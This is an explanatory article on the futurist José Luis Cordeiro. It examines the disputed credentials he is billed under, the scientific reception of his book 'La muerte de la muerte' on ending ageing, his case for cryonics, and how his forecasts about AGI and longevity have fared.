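# José Luis Cordeiro on the singularity and the end of death

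## Who Cordeiro is and the dispute over his credentials

José Luis Cordeiro, born in Caracas in 1962, is a Venezuelan-Spanish engineer, economist and futurist. Spanish-speaking audiences know him best for his forecast that death will be optional by 2045. He means that medicine will be able to cure ageing, and people will die only by accident, violence or choice. He made the case at length in *La muerte de la muerte* ("The Death of Death", 2018), written with the British futurist David Wood, and has also made it on television, at a hearing of the Brazilian Senate and in a campaign for the European Parliament. None of his degrees is in biology or medicine. His critics object to the forecast, and some also object to the titles he uses when presenting it.

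### The ideas he promotes

Cordeiro calls himself a transhumanist, someone who believes people should use technology to overcome biological limits, including ageing and death. His version of transhumanism relies heavily on a forecast about computers. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do any intellectual task a human can. The singularity is the point at which machine intelligence far exceeds human intelligence and change becomes too fast to predict.

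Cordeiro dates AGI to 2029 and the singularity to 2045. Both dates come from Ray Kurzweil, the American inventor who popularised them in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). CogX's *Jose Cordeiro*, a conference speaker page, places his prediction of optional death "in line with" Kurzweil's 2045 and credits it to "exponential advances" in AI, stem cell treatments, organ printing and several other techniques. The medical date therefore depends partly on the computing date, and if AI develops later than predicted, there is much less reason to expect the cures by 2045.

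Newspaper readers do not always learn where the dates came from. *Inteligencia artificial, robots y algo más*, an article in the Argentine daily La Nación, cited *Time* magazine for 2045 and Cordeiro for the idea that the process might begin in 2029. It defined the singularity as the moment when AI passes human cognitive capacity, which is closer to a definition of AGI, and added that such a machine could have feelings of its own.

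### From oil to futurism

The fullest account of Cordeiro's education is Weinstock's *Scholar Profile*, a warm portrait published in early 2020 in the magazine of Alcor, an American cryonics organisation. Venezuela, then rich in oil money, paid his tuition at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where he earned bachelor's and master's degrees in mechanical engineering. He then worked as a petroleum exploration engineer for the oilfield services company Schlumberger, and advised oil companies including BP, ExxonMobil and Venezuela's state-owned PDVSA. He also earned an MBA at INSEAD, the business school in Fontainebleau, and worked in Paris as a consultant for Booz Allen Hamilton. He began his doctorate at MIT, continued it in Tokyo and eventually received it, in interdisciplinary sciences, from the Universidad Simón Bolívar in Caracas.

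He first made a name in economics. In *La segunda muerte de Sucre* (1999), he argued that Ecuador should replace its currency, the sucre, with the US dollar, which it did the following year. HiCue Speakers, which books him for talks, lists companion volumes on Venezuela and on Mexico's choice between pesos and dollars, as well as books on education and energy and one on transhumanism in Korean. From 1996 he also wrote a fortnightly opinion column in *El Universal*, one of Venezuela's main newspapers. He usually wrote about economics and politics, but the column reached general readers whom a transhumanist newsletter could not have, and in October 2020 he used it to mark International Longevity Day.

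Cordeiro has also long held posts in futurist organizations. Danaylov (2017), in *Jose Cordeiro on Longevity and Cryonics Summit*, introduced him to podcast listeners as a co-founder of the Venezuelan Transhumanist Association and a former director of the World Transhumanist Association, now called Humanity+. Weinstock lists him as its vice president in 2020. DES's *José Luis Cordeiro Mateo*, a speaker page for a June 2025 technology conference in Málaga, still billed him as vice chair. The page is good evidence that he was using the title in mid-2025, though it comes from the conference and is not a Humanity+ board list.

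Sources differ on his position at the Millennium Project, an international futures think tank that has since studied how to govern AGI. Danaylov says he chairs its Venezuelan branch, or "node", while CogX calls him the think tank's director and DES calls him its "Board Director". These titles may all be accurate, since he could chair a national node and also sit on the board, but "director" on its own could easily lead an audience to think he runs the organisation.

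### Taking the message to Spain and Latin America

Much of Cordeiro's influence comes from lecturing. In 2014 the Brazilian senators Cristovam Buarque and Paulo Paim requested a public hearing on "the new frontiers of knowledge", and the minutes of the Senado Federal list Cordeiro as the speaker. In February 2016 he gave a keynote lecture, "Towards the Singularity", for the Rafael del Pino Foundation in Madrid, whose notice for the event is titled *José Luis Cordeiro*. DES says he has appeared in programmes with the BBC, CNN and the Discovery Channel.

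In 2017 Cordeiro and his team organized an international summit on longevity and cryonics in Madrid. Such conferences gave a movement that began in California a meeting place in Spain. Cryonics means preserving a legally dead person at very low temperature in the hope of later revival. Cordeiro recommends it as a plan B for people too old to benefit from the treatments he expects. He invited Danaylov to the summit, and Danaylov recorded a 45-minute interview with him in which they discussed religious objections to life extension and the death threats Cordeiro had received.

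Two years later, Cordeiro led the Movimiento Independiente Euro Latino (MIEL, Spanish for "honey") in the European Parliament election of 26 May 2019. Worldcrunch reported that the party had 52 candidates and was targeting more than 2.5 million voters with ties to both Spain and Latin America. Most of its programme dealt with migrants' ordinary grievances. In Rodríguez's interview with him, *Este venezolano lleva la inmortalidad a la campaña electoral europea*, Cordeiro called for recognition of foreign degrees, easier family reunification and an end to visas for visitors from Ecuador, Bolivia, the Dominican Republic and Cuba. He said the party belonged to "the future" rather than to the left or the right.

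Cordeiro's unusual proposal was a European anti-ageing agency with a budget of 10 billion euros of European Union money. He wanted it in Spain, preferably in the Canary Islands, where he saw the beginnings of an anti-ageing industry. He told Rodríguez that he based the figure on similar bodies in the United States and Japan; Weinstock names the American model as the National Institute on Aging. His argument for the agency was partly industrial. He said that Europe has the oldest population of any continent, that Spaniards live longer than almost anyone, and that anti-ageing would probably be the largest industry in the world within about ten years.

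MIEL won 0.03% of the vote and no seat. Gómez, in *Más de 6.000 españoles votaron para vencer a la muerte*, ranks it second to last among 32 lists but gives two vote totals, 6,971 and 6,791, probably because someone swapped two digits. The count doesn't show that MIEL's voters believed Cordeiro's promise about death, as Gómez assumes. A Bolivian-born nurse who wanted her diploma recognised, for example, had reason to vote for MIEL without any view on ageing.

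Evidence of a second MIEL candidacy, in 2024, is much harder to find. The official results from the Junta Electoral Central (2024), Spain's electoral authority, rank the losing lists by votes, and MIEL is not among those with 6,456 votes or more. If the party stood under its own name, it received fewer votes than in 2019 by either of Gómez's figures. The smallest list to win a seat in 2024 received 284,888 votes. The tables count votes by list, so they don't show whether Cordeiro was a candidate on another list.

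### Where the charges come from

The sharpest attack on Cordeiro's credentials came in August 2026. José Pascual Bueno's *¿Nos engañan con facilidad?* ("Are we easily fooled?") appeared on the website of the Spanish Society of Geriatrics and Gerontology (SEGG) on 25 August. Bueno explains there that the text began in 2017 as an exercise for a medical documentation class at the Universidad Católica de Valencia, a series of searches to check how Cordeiro presented himself. He describes Cordeiro as someone who turns up in Spain every few years "selling smoke". NGD's editors reworked the text into *El engaño de la inmortalidad* ("The immortality deception"), which appeared in an online newspaper for Spain's care sector on 29 August.

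SEGG published the piece, but it is one member's opinion, not the verdict of Spain's geriatricians. Bueno belongs to the Senior group, which SEGG created for retired members and which has agreed to supply a monthly opinion article for the society's gazette. Bueno also says the purpose of the exercise was to demonstrate how people try to sell pseudoscience, so its conclusion was decided in advance. Neither point makes the findings wrong, but both are reasons to ask what documents support them.

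NGD says that Singularity University, which is listed on Cordeiro's curriculum vitae, is a private, for-profit corporation and not a traditional university. According to NGD, Singularity University has confirmed in writing that Cordeiro has no employment relationship with it and only took part in a talk on energy years ago. NGD also says that he has no scientific publications and does not collaborate with NASA. It disputes his claims about biology and accuses him of adjusting his forecast, but it does not dispute his degrees.

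### "Founding faculty" and the NASA connection

The claim about the institution is fair, but it is a criticism of the name more than of Cordeiro. Kurzweil and the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis founded Singularity University in 2008 to run short courses on new technologies, and it does not award ordinary degrees. A Spanish reader who sees "professor at Singularity University" will probably imagine a conventional university.

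The written confirmation is a more serious matter, and hosts have introduced Cordeiro in ways that are hard to square with it:

| Year | Host | How the host described him |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Senado Federal | Scientist and professor of "Singularity University – NASA" |
| 2016 | Rafael del Pino Foundation | "Founding Professor and Energy Advisor at Singularity University, NASA, Silicon Valley" |
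| 2017 | Danaylov | "Founding Faculty and Energy Advisor" at Singularity University "in NASA Ames Research Park" |
| 2025 | DES | "Founding faculty at Singularity University in NASA Research Park" |

The conflict may be partly about wording. A school that runs short courses with visiting speakers can call someone faculty without employing him, and NGD reports the denial of employment in the present tense. Cordeiro could have taught in the first courses without a contract and have no connection with the school today. His use of the affiliation goes back to 2009, the year of the first courses, when he spoke at a futurists' conference in Lucerne as a teaching fellow of Singularity University.

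The claim that he gave only a single talk is the most damaging. Nobody would ordinarily describe one guest lecture as founding a faculty, and "Energy Advisor" suggests a continuing role. If NGD paraphrases the letter accurately, his usual title is a considerable exaggeration. But NGD doesn't give the letter's date or the name of the person who signed it, and whoever answered the query from a class in Valencia might only have checked the current payroll. The evidence for Cordeiro is no better. The biographies come from people who were hosting or promoting him, and organisers generally print what a speaker sends them. They show that he has used the title for years, which nobody disputes. The text of the letter, or Singularity University's list of teachers for 2009, would settle the dispute.

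Both sides agree that his subject there was energy, so even on the most generous reading, the post gives him no special standing on cell biology or the treatment of old age.

The NASA claim is easier to resolve. Singularity University had premises in the research park at Ames, a NASA centre in California. Danaylov's version mentions NASA only as part of the university's address. In the Brazilian minutes and the Madrid foundation's notice, the preposition is missing, so NASA looks like the parent institution. The one other link is Cordeiro's MIT thesis, which Danaylov reports was a dynamic model for Freedom, the space station that NASA was then planning and that later became the International Space Station. The thesis is respectable engineering, but writing about a NASA project as a student is not working for NASA, and none of these biographies describes any such work. Whoever shortened the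 line, listeners in Brasília and Madrid had good reason to infer a tie that NGD rightly denies.

There is a similar but smaller discrepancy over Georgetown University. Danaylov writes that Cordeiro "studied" international economics and comparative politics there, while the Rafael del Pino Foundation says he has a degree in those subjects. Weinstock lists Cordeiro's degrees but does not mention Georgetown.

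NGD's statement about Cordeiro's publications is too broad. He has a doctorate and has written comparative studies of constitutions and of telephones and economic development, so its accuracy depends largely on what counts as scientific. The charge looks much stronger if it is limited to scientific publications on ageing. The biographies list books, columns, talks and memberships of honour societies, but no laboratory work and no journal article on the biology of ageing. He has written about that field as an advocate and reporter, so although he could still be right about it, his case has to rest on other people's experiments.

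Cordeiro more or less accepts those terms. When Rodríguez raised his critics in 2019, seven years before the NGD article, Cordeiro pointed to other people's work on animals. He said researchers had almost doubled the lifespan of mice and increased that of worms tenfold, and he did not believe they had done it because they wanted immortal worms. He also said medical specialists are so deep in their own tree that they cannot see the forest. He brought up the word "charlatan" himself, and responded to it by saying that many scientists are afraid to talk about what they do.

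## The book "La muerte de la muerte" and the scientists who answered it

Deusto, an imprint of the Spanish publisher Planeta, published Cordeiro and Wood's *La muerte de la muerte* on 10 April 2018. Portuguese, French, Russian, Turkish, German and Chinese editions followed. Springer, better known for scientific monographs, then published an updated English version, *The Death of Death* (2023), in a series for general readers. Aubrey de Grey, a British gerontologist who has long argued that doctors could treat ageing as repairable damage, wrote the prologue.

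*La muerte de la muerte* argues that ageing is not a law of nature, because some cells divide without limit and some animals barely age. It concludes that engineers can reproduce these traits in people, and that governments should class ageing as a curable disease and fund the cure. Most of the biology at the start is sound, but the problems begin with the claim about engineering.

### Cells and animals that barely age

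When a bacterium splits into two equal halves, it leaves two young cells and no dead one. Cordeiro and Wood note, however, that bacteria which divide unequally do age. They also cite a 2013 experiment on fission yeast, a single-celled fungus. The yeast showed no ageing in good conditions but began to age after stress, when one daughter cell inherited most of the damage. Cordeiro and Wood count some human cells as "biologically immortal", meaning that they can die but do not age. These include germ cells, which produce eggs and sperm, and some stem cells. Cancer cells belong in the same group.

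Their best animal example is the hydra, a freshwater relative of the jellyfish a few millimetres long. The biologist Daniel Martínez followed three groups of hydras for four years and found very low death rates and no drop in reproduction. The gerontologist Caleb Finch coined the term "negligible senescence" for species whose risk of death does not rise during adulthood. The book's examples include a clam that lived for 507 years and a rockfish that reached 205.

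Sceptics accept much of this, and Cordeiro is right that living things do not have to die. The essay *Ciencia y muerte*, by De Andrés, Diéguez and colleagues, a group of scientists and a philosopher, came out of a debate at the University of Málaga. They call bacteria potentially immortal, cite the hydra and the jellyfish *Turritopsis dohrnii*, and agree with Cordeiro on this point. Cordeiro and Wood also quote the physicist Richard Feynman, who remarked in 1964 that physics rules out perpetual motion but that biologists had found nothing that made death inevitable.

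These examples help Cordeiro less than he thinks, because the ways these organisms escape ageing would be of little use to a person. A hydra constantly renews the tissues of its whole body, but someone who replaced their brain cells like that would probably lose the memories stored in the connections between them. *Turritopsis* turns its adult body back into a polyp, an earlier stage of its life, which is a little like an old person becoming an embryo again. Germ cells continue a lineage, but they don't keep the person alive. Scientific American's *Why Can't We Live Forever?* traces every cell in a dying body back through almost four billion years of unbroken division, and notes that a tiny number of them will carry the line on.

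### Telomeres and the price of endless division

Most human cells, unlike cancer cells, can divide only a limited number of times. In 1961 Leonard Hayflick and Paul Moorhead showed that human fetal cells in a dish divide 50 to 60 times and then stop, which is now called the Hayflick limit. The main cause is the shortening of telomeres, the stretches of repeated DNA that cap the ends of chromosomes. A cell cannot copy the tips of its chromosomes, so its telomeres get shorter with each division, and once they are too short it stops dividing. The enzyme telomerase rebuilds telomeres. Germ cells make it, most adult body cells make little or none, and most cancers switch it back on.

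In *I plan to be younger in the future*, an interview with the Swiss magazine Schweizer Monat, Cordeiro said that if cancer could discover immortality, people would too. Researchers have already made human cells immortal in a dish. *Telomeres History Health and Hallmarks of Aging* (2021), a review article, describes a 1998 experiment in which Bodnar and colleagues made normal human cells produce telomerase. The cells gained unlimited capacity to divide, kept normal chromosomes and showed no sign of malignancy. This is the best evidence that researchers can give cells cancer's unlimited capacity to divide without making them cancerous.

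This is harder to do in a whole body, because the limit on cell division also restrains cancer. EvMed Review's *A trade-off that maintains cancer vulnerability* presents work by DeBoy and colleagues (2023) as new evidence that telomere length is a compromise between the risk of cancer and faster ageing. One of Cordeiro and Wood's own examples fits that account, the "Triple" mice of the Spanish biologist María Blasco, which lived about 40% longer than usual. Before the mice were born, Blasco's team had given them extra tumour-suppressing genes along with the telomerase. Doctors cannot do the same to every cell of an adult human.

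Long telomeres do not keep the rest of an animal in repair. The lobster, another of the book's examples, makes telomerase in most of its adult tissues, but Cordeiro and Wood explain that it still dies, often from the effort of moulting an ever larger shell or from infection once it stops moulting.

### The woman who tried it on herself

At the launch in Barcelona, Cordeiro said that an experimental treatment then under way to rejuvenate "the first patient in the world" was a sign of progress. The newspaper report does not include the patient's name, but the description fits Elizabeth Parrish, the American founder of the company BioViva. She endorsed the English edition, which describes her as "patient zero" in telomerase treatments.

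In 2015 Parrish went to Colombia to receive two gene therapies outside any regulated trial, one for telomerase and one meant to preserve muscle. The following year BioViva announced that the telomeres in her white blood cells had grown from 6.71 to 7.33 kilobases, and presented this as a reversal of about twenty years of ageing. The increase is about 9%, but Bradley Johnson, a pathologist at the University of Pennsylvania, pointed out that such measurements typically vary by around 10%, so the whole effect could be noise. Even a real increase in one woman's blood cells, with no comparison group, would not show that the treatment works or that her heart or brain had become younger.

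### Reprogramming cells

Cordeiro also relies heavily on cell reprogramming, which has better evidence behind it. In 2006 the Japanese biologist Shinya Yamanaka turned adult mouse cells into something close to embryonic stem cells by switching on four genes. Cordeiro told Schweizer Monat that these genes "control aging", which is misleading. They reset a cell's type, and this also reverses much of its apparent age. A fully reprogrammed skin cell is no longer a skin cell, and in a living animal it can start a tumour. Researchers therefore try partial reprogramming, in which they switch the genes on for a short time, hoping to undo signs of age before the cell loses its specialised function.

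Cordeiro and Wood report that Juan Carlos Izpisúa, then at the Salk Institute in California, rejuvenated mice by 40%. The mice in his best-known experiment, published in 2016, had a mutation that made them age abnormally fast, so the result is weaker evidence about normal ageing than it may seem from the 40% figure. The 2020 Harvard work on mouse eyes that Cordeiro mentions used three of Yamanaka's four genes and restored some lost vision.

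In January 2026 the company Life Biosciences announced that the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared it to test the same three genes in patients with glaucoma or a stroke-like injury of the optic nerve. This first trial is mainly meant to check safety. Success would matter to people losing their sight and would make partial reprogramming a serious candidate for treating other organs. But the eye is small, enclosed and easy to inject, so treating it is much easier than treating every tissue in the body.

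### What the Barcelona scientists said

Two weeks after the book came out, *Innovadores*, the innovation supplement of the Spanish newspaper El Mundo, put its claims to three researchers in Barcelona. Clemente (2018), in *Tecnología, la fuente de la juventud eterna*, first let co-authors Wood and Cordeiro explain their ideas. Wood expected medicine to change as much as the smartphone had in twenty years, through gene editing, printed organs and devices small enough to travel in the blood. Cordeiro proposed finding out what makes germ cells and cancer cells immortal and imitating it. He said the disruption was coming from big technology companies, not from medicine.

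Ángel Raya, a specialist in regenerative medicine, called the idea scientifically wrong. He said no cell can outlive the organism, because cells need a surrounding system to live in. Taken literally, this is false, since laboratories still grow cells from the tumour that killed Henrietta Lacks, an American woman, in 1951. The book devotes a section to them, and Cordeiro had anticipated the objection, telling Clemente that such cells die with the body only because their food runs out. But Raya's underlying point still holds, because Lacks's cells depend on technicians to feed them and clear away their waste. The example shows that a human cell line can last indefinitely, which Cordeiro's argument requires, but it doesn't support the much harder claim that a body can.

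Raya also argued that repairing a failed part cures the disease it caused but does not necessarily extend the patient's life. This is a good objection to Wood's printed organs, because a patient with a new heart still has old arteries and an old brain, and one of them will fail next. The objection is weaker against reprogramming, which targets ageing itself and might in principle reach many tissues at once.

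Josep Samitier, director of the Institute for Bioengineering of Catalonia, compared the body to a brick house. The atoms in the sand and iron beams remain after the house collapses, he said, but their organisation is hard to preserve. As people age, their bodies stop replacing lost cells and they lose muscle. He expected bioengineering to repair hearts after heart attacks and give people more and better years, but he thought the real problem was that several things fail together.

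Nicholas Stroustrup, who studies ageing at Barcelona's Centre for Genomic Regulation, made the most damaging criticism. He told Clemente that researchers have learned that ageing is many processes going on at once, and that no evidence suggests humans will ever be immortal. If he is right about the biology, there may be no single mechanism to copy from the hydra or the cancer cell. Cordeiro could answer that many processes call for many treatments, which is roughly de Grey's programme, but all of those treatments would have to work together in the same person. Raya thought this would take breakthroughs in two or three fields, and nobody can plan when those will happen.

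Evolutionary theory explains how Cordeiro can be right that no law of nature requires ageing while Stroustrup is right that stopping it is difficult. De Andrés and colleagues describe the British immunologist Peter Medawar's idea that natural selection barely acts on genes whose harm appears after the age at which most wild animals have already died, so these genes accumulate over the generations. The American biologist George Williams added that selection can even favour a gene that helps the young and harms the old. One variant of the mouse gene *p53*, for example, holds back tumours but seems to shorten life by making tissues waste away early. On this view nothing in nature requires ageing, but it has many causes, some of which are useful earlier in life. The Málaga group conclude that science cannot guarantee that anyone will stop ageing, or even affirm that it is possible. Cordeiro and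 Wood concede in their introduction that "we do not yet know" how to do it, but a few lines later they write that the only remaining question is when it will happen.

### Is ageing a disease?

The demand that governments class ageing as a disease has a practical motive. *El sueño de Gilgameš hecho realidad* (Amor Pan, 2019), a critique in a Spanish philosophy journal, quotes a passage claiming that the label would bring in more research money and give the medical, pharmaceutical and insurance industries a clear target. Amor Pan, who works at the bioethics observatory of the Fundación Pablo VI, a Catholic foundation in Madrid, thinks the authors' real aim is funding. They hardly hide it, since the book makes the same industrial pitch as Cordeiro's 2019 election campaign. Their motive doesn't count against the biology, but it shows that the word "disease" is there to attract money and adds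 no evidence that a cure is possible.

Both sides claim support from the ICD-11, the World Health Organization's current classification of diseases, and both overstate that support. NGD holds that the ICD-11 refutes Cordeiro. The preface to the English edition welcomes two ICD-11 codes, describing XT9T as a code for diseases with measurable age-related processes and MG2A as one for diseases that biological ageing makes worse.

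XT9T means "ageing-related". It is an extension code, which a doctor can attach to a diagnosis such as heart failure but cannot use alone. MG2A stands for "ageing associated decline in intrinsic capacity" and is in the chapter for symptoms and signs, so Cordeiro and Wood's explanation of it is wrong. The WHO had planned to call that entry "old age", but dropped the title before the ICD-11 took effect in 2022, after doctors and older people's organisations warned that it would encourage prejudice and careless diagnosis. The ICD-11 recognises that ageing contributes to disease but does not list ageing as one. It also contains no ruling that ageing could never be treated, although NGD's word "refutes" implies that it does. Cordeiro and Wood seem to know that they haven't won this argument, since they ask in their preface which country will be the first to declare ageing a disease.

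### The moral case and its critics

Cordeiro and Wood base their moral case on the number of people who die from ageing. About 150,000 people die each day, two thirds of them from age-related diseases, and in the richest countries the share is nearly 90%. They call this the greatest crime against humanity and appeal to the right to life. That appeal is weaker than their argument from the death toll because, by their own account, the right to life protects a person from being killed by others, and ageing has no culprit. They don't need to appeal to rights, since if a treatment could prevent that much suffering, that would be reason enough to look for it.

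They also answer Bill Gates, who said it seemed egocentric for the rich to fund efforts to live longer while malaria and tuberculosis persist. They reply that, by the same logic, the world should stop cancer research and buy mosquito nets. This is a fair answer to the charge of selfishness, since poor people age too, but it doesn't settle how much to spend on extending life. That depends on the chance of success, and mosquito nets are already known to work.

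De Andrés and colleagues, who oppose the book, report that world life expectancy rose by four years over two decades but healthy life expectancy by only 3.4. Medicine is therefore adding some years of illness along with the years of health. This helps the book's case, because Cordeiro wants treatments that would keep people young, and even partial success at that would be valuable.

Amor Pan objects to the goal as well as the forecast. He argues that people find their identity and greatness in being vulnerable and limited in time, and that a movement which treats frailty as a defect will end up devaluing frail people. He calls transhumanism an "antihumanism". His worry about contempt for dependent old people is reasonable, but doctors already try to prevent frailty without despising their patients. His criticism of how Cordeiro and Wood use sources is stronger. They quote the historian Yuval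 Noah Harari at length on humanity's coming bid for immortality. Amor Pan shows that a few pages later in the same book, Harari writes that hopes of eternal youth in this century are premature. Harari adds that curing cancer, diabetes and the other main killers would let almost everyone reach 90, but would not get them to 150.

Estebaranz Escribano (2020) was friendlier to the book but came to a similar view of the science. In *La ciencia del transhumanismo*, her review for the Spanish journal *Mediaciones Sociales*, she found the book clear, enjoyable and well referenced. Even so, she expects the search for immortality to always be close to its goal but never reach it. She also fears that the rich would get the treatments first and become genetically superior to everyone else. Cordeiro usually answers that new technologies start expensive and quickly become cheap. Wood told Clemente that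 this would also take suitable regulation.

### Would the planet fill up?

Estebaranz Escribano thinks the planet is already overpopulated and that a world without ageing would need birth control. Cordeiro disagrees, and told Clemente that people have been calling the Earth overpopulated for two centuries and that the population is now levelling off. He said that with new technology the planet could hold 70 billion or even 700 billion people, and that any overflow would go to Mars. Five years later he told Schweizer Monat that Thomas Malthus had made the same mistake when London had a million inhabitants, and that the world needs more people because it needs more brains.

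Preventing the 100,000 deaths a day that the book cites would add roughly 36 million people a year, or about 3.7 billion over a century, on top of whatever growth or decline would otherwise occur. This estimate supports Cordeiro so far. The increase would be large but not an explosion, and in countries with few births it would partly offset the population decline that he and Wood describe in their preface.

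The weak point is the birth rate. In the same Swiss interview, Cordeiro predicted that most people would choose a body aged between 20 and 25 and stay sexually active. If they also stayed fertile for centuries, today's low birth rates would be a poor guide to future ones, because women could have children at 40, 90 and 140. When the interviewer raised this, Cordeiro returned to the subject of Malthus. He gives no calculation for the figure of 700 billion in either interview.

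### Cryonics as plan B

Cordeiro and Wood devote a chapter to cryonics, their plan B, which they call "an ambulance to the future". In Estebaranz Escribano's summary, they point out that clinics already preserve eggs, sperm and embryos at low temperature, and they hope that reviving a preserved person, which nobody has ever done, will be possible in the 2040s.

NGD objects that an embryo is not a whole human being, and the difference is largely physical. Ice crystals destroy cells, so cryonics companies and fertility clinics both use vitrification, in which they replace much of the water with protective chemicals and cool the tissue until it sets like glass. An embryo in a clinic is smaller than a full stop, so the chemicals soak through it in minutes and it cools and warms evenly. A human brain weighs well over a kilogram. The chemicals reach its cells slowly and unevenly, they are toxic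 at the doses required, and different parts of the brain cool at different speeds, which can crack the tissue.

Researchers have made more progress than NGD's dismissal suggests. In 2023 a team at the University of Minnesota vitrified rat kidneys, stored them for up to 100 days, warmed them and transplanted them into rats, where they worked well enough to keep the animals alive. In 2025 the German neurologist Alexander German and colleagues reported that slices of mouse hippocampus, a brain region essential for memory, regained electrical activity after vitrification. The same year engineers at Texas A&M University found that solutions that turn to glass at a higher temperature are less likely to crack. These results make it more plausible that hospitals will bank donor organs.

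These results do much less to support cryonics. The Minnesota team started with healthy kidneys, and the German team with fresh tissue. A cryonics patient is legally dead before the procedure begins, was usually old or very ill, and often has a brain already damaged by lack of oxygen. Future doctors would have to reverse that damage, the toxic effects of the chemicals and any cracks, then cure both ageing and whatever killed the patient. Cordeiro can still say that a poor chance of revival is better than burial or cremation, which offer none. Whether it is worth buying depends on the price and on what else the money could do for the people left behind.

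## His dates for AGI and the end of ageing, and how they have fared

Someone who expects to live until doctors can cure ageing has little need for cryonics, so the value of Cordeiro's plan B depends on the dates he predicts. He has been predicting them since at least 2014, when he lectured in Huancayo, Peru. In *El futuro de la tecnología y la tecnología del futuro*, Cordeiro (2014) expected AI to match human intelligence between 2029 and 2045 and medicine to cure ageing within 20 to 30 years. He also made several shorter-term forecasts, which are now old enough to check, and added more in an interview with the Peruvian site Lampadia on the same trip.

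El Mundo's *La tecnología nos hará inmortales* (2015) reported his view that the film *Her*, in which a man falls in love with his operating system, was not so far from reality. The Rafael del Pino Foundation's *Towards the Singularity* summarises his 2016 lecture in Madrid. The American libertarian magazine Reason interviewed him for *How to End Human Stupidity*, and the Lifeboat Foundation's *Can Science Reverse Aging?* shared the video in August 2017. His latest statements come from the podcast Extrapolate with Rob Hof and from *Aging Is Not an Immutable Law of Nature* (2026), an interview with his Bulgarian publisher, Iztok-Zapad.

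Where Cordeiro said "in ten years", the table counts from the year he spoke.

| Said in | Source | Forecast | Due | In December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Cordeiro | AI matches human intelligence | 2029–2045 | Open |
| 2014 | Cordeiro | Ageing cured | 2034–2044 | Open |
| 2014 | Cordeiro | Mice that live 1,000 years | 2024 | Missed |
| 2014 | Cordeiro | A human genome read in one minute for 10 dollars | 2024 | Missed |
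| 2014 | Cordeiro | Free Google broadband for the whole planet | 2020 | Missed |
| 2014 | Cordeiro | Colonisation of Mars begins, with four private missions planned | "The next few years" | Too vague; nobody has gone |
| 2014 | Lampadia | Contact lenses with internet on sale | About 2019 | Missed |
| 2015 | El Mundo | Devices that people love, and that love them back | None | First half met, second too vague |
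| 2016 | Rafael del Pino Foundation | Singularity | About 2040 | Open |
| 2017 | Reason | Indefinite lifespans | 2045 at the latest | Open |
| 2018 | Clemente | The first people who will live 1,000 years are already born | None | Nobody can check before about 2900 |
| 2019 | La Nación | Machines begin to pass humans | From 2029 | Open |
| 2019 | La Nación | No more paraplegics | 2024 | Missed |
| 2019 | La Nación | Free internet for everyone | 2022–2023 | Missed |
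| 2019 | Rodríguez | All types of cancer curable | Before mid-2029 | Open, very unlikely |
| 2023 | Cordeiro and Wood | A genome in one minute for 10 dollars | 2029 | Open |
| 2023 | Cordeiro and Wood | Longevity escape velocity | 2029 | Open, very unlikely |
| 2024 or later | Extrapolate with Rob Hof | Longevity escape velocity | 2030 | Open, very unlikely |
| 2024 or later | Extrapolate with Rob Hof | "Robot politicians" running governments | 2035 | Open |
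| 2026 | Iztok-Zapad | Medicine can "eventually" treat ageing | None | Too vague |

Every forecast here whose deadline has passed was wrong. The one successful forecast, about AI companions, had no deadline. As Cordeiro expected, many people now say they are in love with a chatbot, but there is no agreed test for whether a chatbot can love them back.

Some of Cordeiro's failed predictions came from trusting other people's plans. Google had announced that it would provide free internet from balloons, and Cordeiro repeated this as something that would happen. Google's parent company closed the project in 2021. He also told his audience that Peruvians were taking part in two private Mars missions, which were looking for volunteers. Mars One, the best-known project recruiting volunteers at the time, went bankrupt in 2019.

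Cordeiro's most accurate prediction was about genome sequencing, where he was right about the direction but too optimistic about the speed. By 2024 the lowest commercial price was around 100 dollars, a tenth of what it had been a few years earlier, but sequencing a genome still took hours.

### The argument from doubling

Cordeiro takes his method from Kurzweil, who argues in his "law of accelerating returns" that each generation of technology helps engineers build the next one faster. Kurzweil's main evidence is the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys, which has risen exponentially since long before the microchip.

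In his talks, Cordeiro uses footsteps to explain exponential growth. Thirty steps of one metre each take a person 30 metres. If each step is instead twice as long as the one before, thirty steps cover about 1.07 billion metres, enough to go round the Earth 26 times. His arithmetic is right, and so is his point that people are bad at imagining this kind of growth.

The Human Genome Project is Cordeiro's best example of exponential progress in biology. In Cordeiro and Wood's account, scientists had sequenced only 1% of the genome by 1997, seven years into the project, and critics thought the rest would take far too long. But the amount sequenced was doubling every year, and seven doublings take 1% past 100%. They argue that medicine is now becoming digital, so it will improve the way computers have.

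Sequencing is a measurement, though, and making it cheaper does not by itself cure anyone. The price of sequencing a genome fell from about 3 billion dollars in 2003 to about 100 dollars in 2024, while life expectancy in the United States rose by about two years. Jack Scannell and colleagues calculated in 2012 that drug development had become less efficient, with the number of new drugs approved per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending halving roughly every nine years since 1950.

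Cordeiro's own animal examples show no doubling either. In Huancayo he cited mice that had lived five years, and predicted that within a decade there would be mice that would "probably" live 1,000 years. Nine years later, in Schweizer Monat, the longest-lived mice he cited had still lived only five years. The record holder, a dwarf mouse with a disabled growth hormone receptor, had died in 2003, a week short of its fifth birthday. The tenfold increase in worm lifespan that he cites dates from 2008. These are real results, but if the biology of ageing were advancing exponentially, someone should have beaten them by now.

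### From 20 to 40 to 80

When Reason asked Cordeiro about the objection that immortality is unnatural, he replied that the average lifespan was 20 years two thousand years ago, 40 in the nineteenth century and 80 today, and that the number was "increasing very fast". This is a good answer to the objection, since few people would want to go back to the "natural" figure, but it is much weaker evidence that people will soon live far longer.

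An average lifespan includes people who die in early childhood. Suppose that four of every ten children die at the age of one and the other six live to 60. The average is about 36. If doctors then save all four children, and they also live to 60, the average rises to 60 although no adult lives longer. Cordeiro and Wood say in their book that many people once died in childhood, but the 20–40–80 sequence does not show this.

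In the United States, life expectancy at birth rose from about 47 years in 1900 to about 78 in 2023, a gain of 31 years. Over the same period, the remaining life expectancy of a 65-year-old rose from about 12 years to about 19.5, a gain of between seven and eight. Those extra years in old age are a considerable achievement, but they are only about a quarter of the gain at birth.

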